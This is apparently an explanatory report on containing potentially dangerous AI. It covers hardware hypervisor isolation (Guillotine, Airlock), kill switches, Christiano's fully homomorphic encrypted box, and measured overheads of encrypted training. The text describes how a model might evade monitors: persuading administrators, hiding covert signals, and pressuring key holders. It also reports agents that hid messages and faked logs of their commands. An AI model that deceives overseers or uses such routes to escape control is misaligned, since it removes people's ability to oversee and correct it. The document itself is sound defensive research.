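The model reaches every device through a port, which is a permission to use that one device. Suppose the model is answering a question and needs a document from a database on another computer.

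1. A model core writes the request into the shared memory, which interrupts a hypervisor core. The hardware limits the rate of interrupts so that the model cannot overwhelm its guards with them.
2. The hypervisor core reads and logs the request and decides whether it is reasonable. One part of the hypervisor, the misbehaviour detector, can examine the request and the model's internal state.
3. If the request passes, the hypervisor core opens an encrypted connection to the database. Its certificate identifies it as a Guillotine machine, so the database's operator knows that a potentially dangerous model may be behind the request.
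4. The hypervisor core receives the document, can check or alter it, and puts it in the shared memory for the model.

The model has no network connection of its own, but its approved requests can still reach an outside database. The design is therefore not air-gapped, although Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, describes it that way.

A Guillotine hypervisor refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to stop models from working together to improve themselves. This rule would not have been enough at OpenAI, where each hypervisor would also have needed to detect messages hidden in seemingly ordinary use of the shared package service.

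Much therefore depends on the detector, which Mickens and colleagues do not specify. They list existing methods it could use, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, or interrupting its computation when the internal activity looks dangerous. OpenAI now does some of this, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. Developers can therefore inspect a model this closely without new chips, but Guillotine would also put the inspector where the model cannot tamper with it.

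### Cutting the cables

If the detector raises an alarm, Guillotine can move the model through six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal restrictions |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports but keeps running, so that staff can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
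| Decapitation | The switches also damage the cables, so staff must replace them to restart the model |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

The hypervisor and the administrators' control console also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) applies the same principle in software. An agent cannot start without its supervising program and must stop taking consequential actions if it loses contact for too long.

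Edera, a company that sells hypervisors, considers the most extreme measures closer to science fiction than engineering. Its *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* argues that a plan that includes burning down buildings should make people question the threat model. That objection is weak against the offline level, which amounts to unplugging the machine. The two levels beyond it mainly guard against people reconnecting the machine, which can do nothing without power. None of the levels can retrieve a message, or a copy of the model, that has already left.

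Seven administrators share control of the console. They need five votes to loosen the restrictions but only three to tighten them. Three votes are also enough to order the hardware destroyed, according to Mickens and colleagues. A model that had won over four administrators could therefore neither free itself nor stop the other three from shutting it down. If it had an independent 20% chance of persuading each administrator, it would win over at least five about 0.5% of the time. At 50% each, it would do so about 23% of the time. The real risk would probably be higher than these figures, because administrators who hear the same argument tend to make the same mistakes.

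*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting controls inside AI chips, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The chips would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of one-time numbers, which the paper acknowledges may raise fears of leaks from air-gapped data centres. That concern is fair, because 10 kilobytes is about 80,000 bits, while an oracle limited to twenty yes-or-no answers releases only 20 bits.

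*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing a suspicious model instead of shutting it down, because a shutdown also stops harmless work and staff may not be sure that anything is wrong. In the paper's simulations of an NVIDIA A100 GPU, making one of the chip's caches eight times slower to respond reduced the speed of a typical text-generating computation by 80%. This had almost no effect on the computation for reading a prompt, but shrinking the cache slowed that computation by a similar amount. Slowing a model gives people more time to investigate, but it won't stop a model that needs to send only one harmful request.

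### Rules for operators

Guillotine can't contain a dangerous model that developers run on other machines. Mickens and colleagues therefore want the law to require Guillotine-style hypervisors for models that pose systemic risk, a category already in the EU's AI Act. Regulators would issue the certificates that identify Guillotine machines, and could check over the network that a model was running on approved hardware and software.

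Inspectors would also visit in person to check the hardware seals and kill switches. They would look for added equipment too, because a model might persuade a technician to install more processors for it. Mickens and colleagues admit that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They suggest rewarding companies that use it by reducing their legal liability if something still goes wrong.

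### Confidential computing protects in the other direction

Confidential computing sounds similar but has nearly the opposite purpose, because it protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. For example, a hospital could rent a confidential virtual machine to analyse patient records, and the processor would prevent the cloud company's hypervisor from reading them. The hospital could also use a process called attestation to check which software the machine had started with.

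Guillotine also uses attestation to check the hardware and hypervisor before anyone loads a model. But its hypervisor has to be able to see everything the model does. An ordinary confidential virtual machine would hide a hostile model from the hypervisor, and the encryption would not restrict the model's requests to the outside.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential computing for confinement. It puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and lets the agent reach files and the network only through the supervisor. The supervisor's rules would still apply even if the agent took over its own operating system or cooperated with a compromised host. The agent receives fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with real ones only in approved requests, so if the agent found another way onto the network, it would not have the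 user's real passwords.

Unlike Guillotine, Airlock exists as a working prototype. Abdollahi and colleagues ran an agent on 12 tasks, six times each, with and without Airlock. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 seconds without it, or about 7% longer. Adding a tamper-proof log raised the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11% longer than without Airlock, mostly because each new secure web connection waited about a quarter of a second for an outside ledger to record it. Such a log could help investigators in cases like OpenAI's, where agents faked records of what their commands did.

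These figures are low partly because Airlock confined only the agent's tools and the program that ran them. The model itself ran on OpenAI's servers, and waiting for it took up more than 70% of the total time. The time spent on the local machine, a better measure of Airlock's overhead, rose by 33%. Abdollahi and colleagues also had to imitate the necessary security features on a small development board, because no commercial processor with them was available. They do not claim to have closed every covert channel, and their guarantees do not cover physical attacks or the misuse of services that the agent has permission to use.

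The supervisor in Airlock also cannot read the agent's private memory, because the two run in isolated virtual machines. It sees which files and connections the agent requests, but not the computation behind those requests. Guillotine's guards can inspect much more, but the design requires new hardware. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes Guillotine as a hypervisor for commodity processors, with custom chips later, but the separation of cores depends on special hardware from the start. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that new chips typically take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old ones takes even longer.

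The closest commercial counterpart to Guillotine is NVIDIA's reference design for controlling agents, which combines a secure runtime with the company's BlueField-4 chip. In a related NVIDIA system, network controls run on BlueField-4, independently of the host's operating system. This resembles Guillotine's hypervisor cores, but it controls network traffic and does not isolate the processor cores and memory that the model uses.

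### What would still have to go right

Guillotine can fail if any of its trusted parts has a flaw, including the chips and the hypervisor with its detector. Mickens and colleagues try to reduce the risk by keeping the hypervisor simple. For instance, it doesn't have to share a core among competing customers, so it needs no complicated scheduler. Edera's staff thought this was the most valuable idea in the paper. A smaller program is also easier to verify mathematically, as researchers have done for the operating system kernel seL4.

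The hardware would also support a proof like the one in *Containment Verification*. That proof depends on every effect passing through the verified layer, and a model core with no wire to the network has no obvious way around that layer. But nobody knows how to write a specification for the detector, which has to recognise bad intentions in an unfamiliar model. Mickens and colleagues accept that the best methods differ from model to model, and Edera objects that every new type of AI might then need its own monitoring.

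Even a correct hypervisor has to let some requests out. Edera points out that modern agents publish code and manage other computers as part of their work, and that a model that can write a convincing email does not need to escape its container to influence people. Screening those emails in the hypervisor raises the gatekeeper's problem again, with many more messages to judge.

That volume could also make Guillotine slow, because every exchange with a GPU has to go through a hypervisor core. Edera criticises the paper for not addressing this. Abdollahi and colleagues measured about 10 microseconds for a signal to travel between two protected virtual machines and back, which allows a rough estimate. If a model normally takes 10 milliseconds to produce a token and each exchange adds 10 microseconds, a token would take 1.1 times as long with 100 exchanges and twice as long with 1,000. Both are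 well below the factor of ten that Babcock and colleagues thought responsible developers might accept, but the estimate leaves out the time needed to inspect each exchange, which could easily be longer than the signalling time.

Training would be even harder. Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine for finished models, but OpenAI's September incident happened during training. A large training run keeps changing the model's parameters and moves enormous amounts of data between processors. Inspecting all of this traffic with hypervisor cores could slow the run far more than it would slow a finished model answering questions.

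## Christiano's cryptographic box: running an AI that is encrypted from its surroundings

Guillotine removes the wires and shared caches that would let a model reach its guards, but any route its designers overlooked stays open. In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed a box that does not depend on listing every route. The developer encrypts the AI, runs it without ever decrypting it, and keeps the key somewhere else. Nothing around the AI, including the computer it runs on, can then distinguish what it computes from meaningless numbers.

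### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Ordinary encryption protects a file only until someone needs to use it, because the computer has to decrypt it first. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) removes that step. Anyone can compute on the encrypted data, but the result is also encrypted, so only the holder of the key can read it. Cryptographers suggested the idea in 1978, but nobody knew how to do it until Craig Gentry published a working scheme in 2009. Gentry explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that such a scheme has four procedures.

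- Key generation produces a public key, which anyone may have, and a secret key.
- Encryption uses the public key to turn a message into a ciphertext. It mixes in random numbers, so the same message gives a different ciphertext each time.
- Evaluation takes some ciphertexts and a description of a computation, and produces a ciphertext of the result. It does not need the secret key.
- Decryption uses the secret key to turn a ciphertext back into a message.

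The evaluation step makes FHE unusual. Gentry requires that the result of a computation take no longer to decrypt than a fresh ciphertext, however long the computation was. This rules out schemes that just attach a description of the computation to the ciphertext and leave the work to whoever decrypts it.

Christiano's proposal also requires the encryption scheme to be semantically secure. This means that an attacker who chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them has no feasible way to tell which it is with noticeably better accuracy than chance.

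### A toy example

The simplest version of FHE, which Gentry developed with three colleagues, uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, pick a small random number m′ that is even if m is 0 and odd if m is 1. Then add a random multiple of p:

c = m′ + pq

To decrypt c, find the nearest multiple of p and see how far away it is. An even distance means 0, and an odd distance means 1. With p = 101, three encryptions might look like this:

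| Bit | Small number m′ | Multiple of 101 | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 × 101 = 707 | 710 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 × 101 = 404 | 409 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 × 101 = 909 | 911 |

Someone who doesn't know the key, 101, can still add the first and third ciphertexts to get 1,621. The key holder divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 5, which is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1. Adding ciphertexts therefore computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the hidden bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying ciphertexts computes AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. For example, 710 × 409 = 290,390, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101. Since 15 is odd, the product decrypts to 1.

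Programmers can rewrite any computation as a circuit of XOR gates, AND gates and the constant 1. Someone who can add and multiply ciphertexts can therefore run any program on data they can't read. They can even run a program they can't read, because a program is data for an interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions.

Anyone could guess a key as small as 101. An attacker with exact multiples of p could also find a much larger key quickly, using Euclid's algorithm. The small numbers added to each multiple defeat this method, and nobody knows a fast way to find p from near-multiples when the numbers are large enough. With the security setting at 100, Gentry's suggested sizes give a key of 10,000 bits and, for each encrypted bit, a ciphertext of about ten billion bits, or more than a gigabyte. His original scheme, based on geometric grids called lattices, was more complicated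 but more efficient.

### Noise and bootstrapping

The distance from a ciphertext to the nearest multiple of p is called its noise. Adding ciphertexts increases the noise slowly, but multiplying them multiplies their noises. In the toy example, noises of 3 and 5 became 15. Multiplying that result by 409 again raises the noise to 75, which is more than half of 101. The nearest multiple of 101 is now the next one up, 26 away. Since 26 is even, the ciphertext decrypts to 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

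A scheme like this can therefore do only a limited number of multiplications before its answers become unreliable. Gentry found a way to reduce the noise without giving anyone the secret key. Decryption removes noise, and because decryption is a computation, a computer can do it under encryption.

A step called bootstrapping reduces the noise in a ciphertext that has become too noisy. The ciphertext's owner has already published her secret key, encrypted with a second public key. The computer encrypts the noisy ciphertext with that second key too, so the bit is now under two layers of encryption. It then runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted ciphertext and the encrypted secret key, which removes the inner layer and leaves the outer one. The result is a ciphertext of the same bit, and its only noise comes from running the decryption procedure. Repeating this step lets the computation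 continue indefinitely.

Gentry compares it to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes, with gloves that stiffen after a minute. The jeweller gives them a series of boxes, each containing the key to the one before. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the box inside the next one, unlocks it there and carries on.

The method works only if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure, plus one more gate, before the noise gets too large. The whole-number scheme can't quite do this, because dividing by p takes too many multiplications. Gentry and his colleagues solved this by publishing a hint, a long list of numbers in which a secret few add up to 1/p. Decryption then needs only a short sum, but the scheme's security now also depends on nobody being able to find those few numbers.

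### The proposal

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) imagines a self-improving AI called Hal, which may be indifferent to people. Hal's developers want it to design a safe AI. Even if they refused to read anything Hal wrote, it would still be running on a computer that gives off heat and radio waves, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those.

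His procedure goes as follows.

1. The developers generate a key pair and keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run Hal.
2. They encrypt Hal's code, along with all the information about the world that Hal might need.
3. The computer runs Hal under encryption for a fixed time. Hal can write one message of a fixed length, which is also encrypted.
4. The developers delete Hal.
5. A second program, the verifier, checks the message under encryption. It produces one encrypted bit, which is 1 if the message contains the code of an AI that is provably safe.
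6. The developers decrypt that bit. If it is 0, they decrypt nothing else.
7. If it is 1, they run the new AI, still under encryption, and decrypt only its output.

The verifier acts as a gatekeeper, and nobody can talk to it. Hal no longer exists when the verifier starts, and the verifier is supposed to be simple enough for people to prove how it behaves. Hal could try to write a message that exploits a bug in the verifier, but the verifier also runs under encryption, so the worst possible result is that it accepts the message.

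Some commenters doubted that FHE could do this. One cited a proof by Boaz Barak and others that no method can scramble every program so that people can run it without learning how it works. Christiano answered that the proof concerns a different problem, called obfuscation, in which whoever runs the program can read its results. In his box the results stay encrypted.

### Why Hal could not send a signal

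The argument that the box confines Hal is a reduction, which shows that if Hal could affect its surroundings in any detectable way, someone could use Hal to break the encryption.

Suppose an observer receives an encrypted program. It is either Hal or a harmless program that prints zeros, padded to the same length, and he has to say which. He puts it on a computer in a room full of aerials, thermometers and anything else he likes, and runs it. If Hal can affect the room, some detector will sound an alarm more often when the program is Hal. The observer answers "Hal" when the alarm sounds and "harmless" when it doesn't. If the two programs are equally likely, his chance of being right is

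½ + ½ × [P(alarm | Hal) − P(alarm | harmless)]

Suppose the alarm sounded in 60% of Hal's runs and 50% of the harmless program's. If each program were equally likely to be running, someone guessing from the alarm which one it was would be right 55% of the time. That would mean telling two encrypted messages apart better than chance without the key, which semantic security rules out. So if the encryption is secure, the two alarm rates must be almost identical. The computer still gives off heat and radio waves, but nobody could use them to tell whether it was running a superintelligence or a program that prints zeros.

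Lampson had to list his covert channels one by one, whereas the reduction also covers channels that nobody has thought of. Hal's cleverness doesn't matter as long as the mathematical problem behind the encryption is too hard for Hal to solve. Christiano says that he might be wrong about the mathematics, but that if he is right, an AI has no opportunity to outthink him.

The reduction assumes that nothing in the room contains the secret key and that the room's physics does not allow computations that the encryption relies on being infeasible. Christiano accepts that his proof would fail if physics turned out very different from what physicists expect, or if quantum computers could solve the underlying problem.

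### A computer that cannot follow the program

In an ordinary sandbox, the data a program is processing affects what the computer does. For example, a program might run a long calculation if a secret bit is 1 and a short one if it is 0, so anyone who times it learns the bit.

An encrypted computation can't do this, because the computer does not know which way the program has branched. It has to run both calculations and combine their results a and b using the encrypted bit s:

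s × a + (1 − s) × b

This equals a when s is 1 and b when s is 0, but the computer performs the same operations either way. A computation whose sequence of operations does not depend on its data is called data-oblivious.

One commenter suggested that Hal could send a kind of Morse code by alternating pauses with long and short computations, and mentioned processor flaws such as Spectre. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause. Hal could decide to wait, but the computer would keep adding and multiplying at the same rate. For the same reason, Hal could not change its workload to cause hardware errors, the most serious worry about davidad's deterministic sandbox.

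The numbers in the computer's memory do depend on Hal's code, so another commenter suggested that Hal, if it knew the public key, could encrypt different things until it found one whose ciphertext looked like a message. That would work with some simple forms of encryption, but FHE ciphertexts also depend on random numbers that Hal never sees, so it can't predict what its thoughts will look like when encrypted.

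Data-oblivious computation is secure because its steps don't depend on the data, but this also makes it slow. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, an ordinary program checks about 20 entries, halving the list each time. An encrypted search has to process all million, because skipping half of them would reveal that the answer was in the other half. Gentry points out that nobody can avoid this extra work without giving up some privacy.

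The developers can't see what Hal is doing either. Guillotine's hypervisor can pause a model and read its memory, but the developers of an encrypted AI could not tell whether it had stopped working on its task. They could run a monitor under encryption and decrypt only its verdict, but they would have to trust the monitor without being able to check what had triggered it.

### What the encryption does not protect

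The guarantee applies only while everything stays encrypted. Once the developers decrypt an answer, they face the same problems as with any other question-answering system. Christiano therefore thinks the box is safest for problems with one correct answer that a program can check.

Hal might also give the developers nothing. A commenter argued that this might be its best strategy, because disappointed developers would probably try again with a similar AI and more computing power. The fixed time limit stops Hal from stalling forever but does not make it cooperate.

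The secret key is another weak point, because the people who hold it might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano agreed this was a problem. He hoped developers could eventually destroy the original key and keep a restricted one that could decrypt only approved outputs, but he had no complete method for making one. Bootstrapping adds a further risk because it requires the developers to publish an encrypted copy of the secret key. A key holder who decrypted anything he received could be handed that copy and end up decrypting the key itself.

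Key holders might also release Hal without receiving any message, because they would know they were running a superintelligence and could work out for themselves how it might threaten them. One commenter imagined that it could create human-like minds inside the box and torture them until someone let it out. Christiano answered that running an AI in this way is no worse than having its code exist, since people can frighten themselves about code that nobody has run. Another commenter thought that running it makes the danger feel more real. This seems right, because switching off a running machine might kill someone, while deleting an unused file would not.

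Bugs matter in fewer places than they do in an ordinary sandbox. The computer that runs Hal can have any number of them, because the proof already assumes that computer is hostile. But the computers that create the key, encrypt Hal and decrypt the result must work correctly and leak nothing. Christiano warned in his original post that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from the radiation those computers give off. He thought engineers could build the system with reasonable confidence, because most failures in practice come from the software around the encryption, and this system would have very little of it. One critic still preferred a simple rule denying access, since more people could check it for mistakes.

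Finally, nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. Such a proof is unlikely to come soon, because it would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Experts have tried and failed to solve these problems, which is good evidence that human attackers will fail but weaker evidence that a superintelligence will. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) describes a project, inspired by Christiano's post, that aims to avoid relying on such problems. A later commenter on the post recommends secure multi-party computation (MPC), which splits the AI among several computers, for the same reason.

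### The verifier nobody can build

Christiano called the safety test the weak point of his scheme. Yudkowsky objected that developers would probably never need the test. It would be useful only to people who could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designed was safe, but who could not build a safe AI themselves, a combination he thought very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would help trusted programmers preserve an AI's goals while it improved itself. Checking a finished mind from a hostile designer would require much stronger proofs. Another commenter argued that by the time developers could build such a test, they would also be able to build something that made it unnecessary.

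Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to build a safe AI before a dangerous one. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. The verifier would only have to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. It could reject many safe AIs without doing any harm, but it would have to reject every dangerous one, because Hal would be looking for one that it wrongly accepts.

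Yudkowsky has the stronger argument. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a definition of safety, but nobody knows how to write that definition for a general AI. If the definition has a gap, Hal can supply a flawless proof that an unsafe program meets it.

Christiano suggested a less ambitious use of the box, which is to ask an AI for a short program that correctly predicts some physical measurements. The verifier would run the program, compare its predictions with the data, and output only whether the AI had found a very simple explanation. Programmers could write that verifier today. A physicist would learn from it whether a simple law exists, but not what the law is.

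### Ten times slower on twenty times the processors

Christiano guessed that under FHE, each operation of an ordinary processor would take about 300 encrypted ones, and that with the cryptography of 2010 and purpose-built hardware, a program might run a couple of billion times slower. He would not have been surprised if clever people reduced the slowdown to a factor of a hundred.

A commenter pointed out that memory could slow an encrypted program even more. If the encryption hides which memory location the program is writing to, the computer has to update every location each time. A program with 500 megabytes of memory would then run 500 million times slower for that reason alone. The commenter added that a neural network would largely avoid the problem, because its connections are fixed in advance and each simulated neuron uses only the neurons connected to it. This was a good guess in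 2010, when few people expected the most capable AI systems to be neural networks.

Christiano agreed that ordinary programs would be very slow, but noted that Lisp, a language many AI researchers used, suits encrypted computation better. He thought that if cryptographers could keep the overhead per operation constant, a large Lisp program might run ten times slower on twenty times as many processors.

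That is 200 times as much computing, an overhead still 20 times Babcock and colleagues' limit of about ten. A developer who cared only about waiting time would mind this less, but would still have to buy the processors. The figure was also a guess about cryptography that did not yet exist. In 2024, *FHE can't save us* put the overhead at between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and argued that commercial incentives would work against the idea even if the overhead fell.

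Years after his original post, Christiano replied to the question about pausing. He still thought the cryptography was sound, but said he no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

### Trask's encrypted network

Andrew Trask, who blogs as iamtrask (2017), published code that trains a small neural network while its parameters stay encrypted. Most earlier work had encrypted the data, but Trask left the data readable and encrypted the network so that a company could train its model on other people's computers without anyone being able to steal it.

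Homomorphic encryption allows addition and multiplication, but a neural network also needs functions such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. Trask replaced it with the first few terms of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the sigmoid for small inputs. His encryption also worked only on whole numbers, so he multiplied everything by a large constant and rounded the results. With a constant of 1,000, for example, 0.2 × 0.5 becomes 200 × 500 = 100,000, and dividing by 1,000 twice gives 0.1.

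He first trained a network to compute XOR, then one to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In about nine minutes, the second network processed 1,042 reviews, or about two a second, and classified 75.6% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a running score during training, so it doesn't show how well the network would do on new reviews. The program had also used the unencrypted correct answers to pick out the most informative words before training began, so the encrypted network did not have to learn everything itself. To display its progress, the program decrypted each prediction, which means the secret key was on the same computer as the network. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but a real box would have to keep the key separate from the network.

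The encryption itself was weak. Trask chose a scheme by Zhou and Wornell because it was easy to explain, and warned that it was possibly less secure than the alternatives. The year before, Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay (2016) had described three attacks on it in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*. In one, which they carried out in practice, the attacker recovers the secret key by having a few specially built ciphertexts decrypted. This would matter for Trask's plan if the people training the network could send the owner ciphertexts of their own and learn what they decrypted to. Trask presented his method as working with any scheme that can add and multiply, so a better scheme could avoid this attack.

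Trask also claimed that encryption could control a superintelligence. He wrote that without the key it could only "predict jibberish", and that the whole outside world would look encrypted to it. The second claim is wrong, because the network receives its inputs in a form it can use, which is how it learned to classify the reviews. An encrypted superintelligence could likewise understand whatever its developers gave it.

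Critics in an online discussion of the post objected that encrypting an AI does nothing to make it want what people want, and that a superintelligence might still persuade someone to use the key. Some thought the method was better suited to protecting a model from thieves, the first of the two benefits Trask listed. In Trask's demonstration, the model's owner can decrypt individual predictions, but there is no verifier to decide which ones are safe to read.

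## Encrypted training in practice: how much slower it is

Trask's tutorial network trained quickly because it was tiny and its encryption was weak. At the usual level of security, the latest system for fine-tuning a language model under encryption takes almost eleven minutes to run one training step on 16 short texts, even though its model has only two layers. Without encryption, the same step should take about a hundredth of a second.

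Researchers rarely report that second figure. They usually compare a new encrypted system with an older one, so they can report a large speed-up without giving the overhead, the figure someone building a cryptographic box needs.

### Where the time goes

Most recent systems use CKKS, an FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once. Even with this packing, several things still slow training down.

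Encryption makes the data much larger. In the settings of *Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted text generation, a ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers and consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits. At that maximum size, it takes up about 29 megabytes, or 7,000 bits per number, compared with about 16 in an ordinary language model. Kun (2026), who works on Google's compiler for homomorphic encryption, also reports that his largest demonstration programs need about 40 gigabytes of keys and that encrypted language models need hundreds.

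Each multiplication also takes more work, because the computer has to multiply the polynomials and then perform a slow step called key switching, which turns the product back into something the original key can decrypt. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, timed a matrix product of the size their model uses at 0.28 seconds with one matrix encrypted and 1.26 seconds with both. Most published systems use the faster kind, with one matrix encrypted, because they protect a customer's data from the company that runs the model and leave most or all of the model's weights (its parameters) readable. Christiano's box has to hide the weights as well, so it needs the slower kind.

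Rho and colleagues found bootstrapping to be over 100 times slower than a multiplication, and their ciphertexts allow nine multiplications before they need it. In *ReBoot* (2025), a system for small networks, bootstrapping takes up to 86% of the time in each training step. *MOAI* (2026) reports that it takes only about 14% of the time needed to pass one token through Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, because the model's very wide matrices take most of that time.

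Programmers also have to replace every function that FHE can't compute with a polynomial, as Trask did with the sigmoid. Softmax, which language models use to turn a list of scores into probabilities, needs exponentials, division and the largest score in the list, and all three are awkward. Rho and colleagues replaced it with a function that needs only exponentials of negative numbers, which they calculate as

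eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

With k = 10, the computer divides x by 1,024, adds 1 and squares the result ten times. For x = −1 this gives 0.3677, and the true value is 0.3679. The change cut the time for that part of the model from 9.0 seconds to 1.4.

A polynomial like this is accurate only over a limited range of inputs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses its ranges by running the unencrypted model on sample texts and recording its internal values. The developers of a sealed AI could not see those values, which would also change during training. They would have to choose wider ranges to be safe, and these need longer polynomials and more multiplications.

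Finally, encrypted training uses AI chips inefficiently. The chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer, but Fan and colleagues' system does exact arithmetic on integers of about 60 bits. Kun mentions a newer scheme, Gentry-Lee, that might suit these chips better because its designers optimised it for multiplying matrices.

### Training, from 2019 to 2026

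In 2019, Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues published *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data*, which they described as the first attempt to train a deep network entirely under FHE. The task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. They shrank the images to 8 × 8 pixels and used a network with 2,778 weights. One batch of 60 images took 9 hours and 24 minutes on a single processor thread, or 40 minutes on 30 threads of a 32-core Intel Xeon machine. At the faster speed, one pass through the training images would take 28 days, and the 50 passes they used in their unencrypted tests would take almost four years.

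So they did not train the network under encryption. They checked that one encrypted batch gave exactly the same result as an unencrypted one, and took their 96% accuracy from an unencrypted run with the same rounding. The 40 minutes also came from settings they describe as insufficiently secure. Stronger settings made most operations 40 to 60 times slower, although each ciphertext could then hold 30 times as many images.

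They estimated that encrypted training was four or five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training. This looks too low for their own network, which took 40 minutes to process an encrypted batch. An ordinary computer should process such a batch unencrypted in about a millisecond, so encryption made it about 2.4 million times slower.

*ReBoot* trains networks of a similar size at the standard level of security. On two Xeon processors, a step takes 190 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 630 seconds for one with two hidden layers. In three encrypted runs on MNIST, the smaller network's accuracy during training matched that of an unencrypted copy. A network with just three neurons was no faster, at 198 seconds per step, because a nearly empty ciphertext takes as long to process as a full one. Demonstrations on tiny networks can therefore make FHE look worse than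 it would on a large one.

Rho and colleagues fine-tuned a two-layer language model in the style of BERT, an early Google model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a matrix of existing weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the model uses W + AB. For a 768 × 768 matrix, A and B together have 3,072 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. Under encryption, LoRA also lets W stay unencrypted, so only the thin matrices need the slower kind of multiplication.

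A training step on one text took 61 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The same step took 424 seconds when training all the weights with ordinary softmax. With eight cards, one pass through the training data took about 7 hours for one of the smaller tasks and 202 hours for the largest. The encrypted model averaged 0.66 on six language tests, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning.

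*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps Rho's model and speeds up the encrypted arithmetic. Packing 16 texts together reduces the rotations (operations that move numbers around inside a ciphertext) in one group of matrix products from 102,480 to 480. Some functions are also calculated during bootstrapping, with almost no extra computation. The 650 seconds given in the abstract for fine-tuning is the time for one batch of 16 texts on an NVIDIA H200, not for the whole job. One of the tasks has about 3,700 training texts, so a single pass through them would take about 42 hours.

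Zhang and colleagues' claim of an eightfold speed-up also needs care. Rho and colleagues used a proprietary library, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the older method with an open one and ran it on their own hardware. It took 327 seconds per text, compared with 41 for the new method. But Rho and colleagues had reported 61 seconds on a much cheaper card, and the new method is only 1.5 times faster than that.

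Bootstrapping now takes 63% of the time in *FELID*, so even if matrix products took no time at all, it would run less than twice as fast. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) avoids much of this computation by having the data's owner carry out the non-linear steps on her own computer. That makes sense for protecting medical records, but if the same method were used to confine an AI in a cryptographic box, someone outside the box would have to keep handling the AI's internal values.

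### Running a finished model

Inference, which means using a model after training, needs no gradients or weight updates, so researchers have done it under encryption with much larger models. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens in 366 seconds, using one NVIDIA H100. An older method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. They also cite a system that split the work of running the similar Llama-2-7B across eight RTX 4090s and took 85 seconds, or 680 seconds of processor time in total. *TurboFHE* (2026) automates this kind of splitting, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing.

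Fan and colleagues' paper still has "XXX" in place of the encrypted model's quality score, though the model gave the expected next token in three test runs. The 366 seconds may also be for a less secure system, because longer coefficients weaken the encryption and the paper's appear to be about 2,200 bits long. *Cachemir* uses polynomials of the same length but keeps its coefficients to 1,763 bits to reach the standard level of security.

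### Speed-ups and their baselines

In a rare direct comparison, Kun reports that a small network that detects credit card fraud took 2 seconds encrypted and half a millisecond unencrypted, both on an ordinary processor, so encryption made it about 4,000 times slower. The network is small enough to need no bootstrapping, and its weights are not encrypted.

He also reports that colleagues ran a larger encrypted program, a recommender model, in about half a second on a graphics processor. The unencrypted version takes 10 milliseconds, so he calculates a 50-fold slowdown. Kun notes, however, that the unencrypted version ran on an ordinary processor. It would probably run faster on a graphics processor too.

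| Work | Encrypted computation | Time and hardware | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nandakumar and colleagues | Training, 60 images | 40 minutes, 30 CPU threads | Unencrypted training (their estimate) | 10,000 to 100,000 times slower |
| *ReBoot* | Training, one step | 190 seconds, two CPUs | Earlier encrypted systems | 3.4 to 8.8 times faster |
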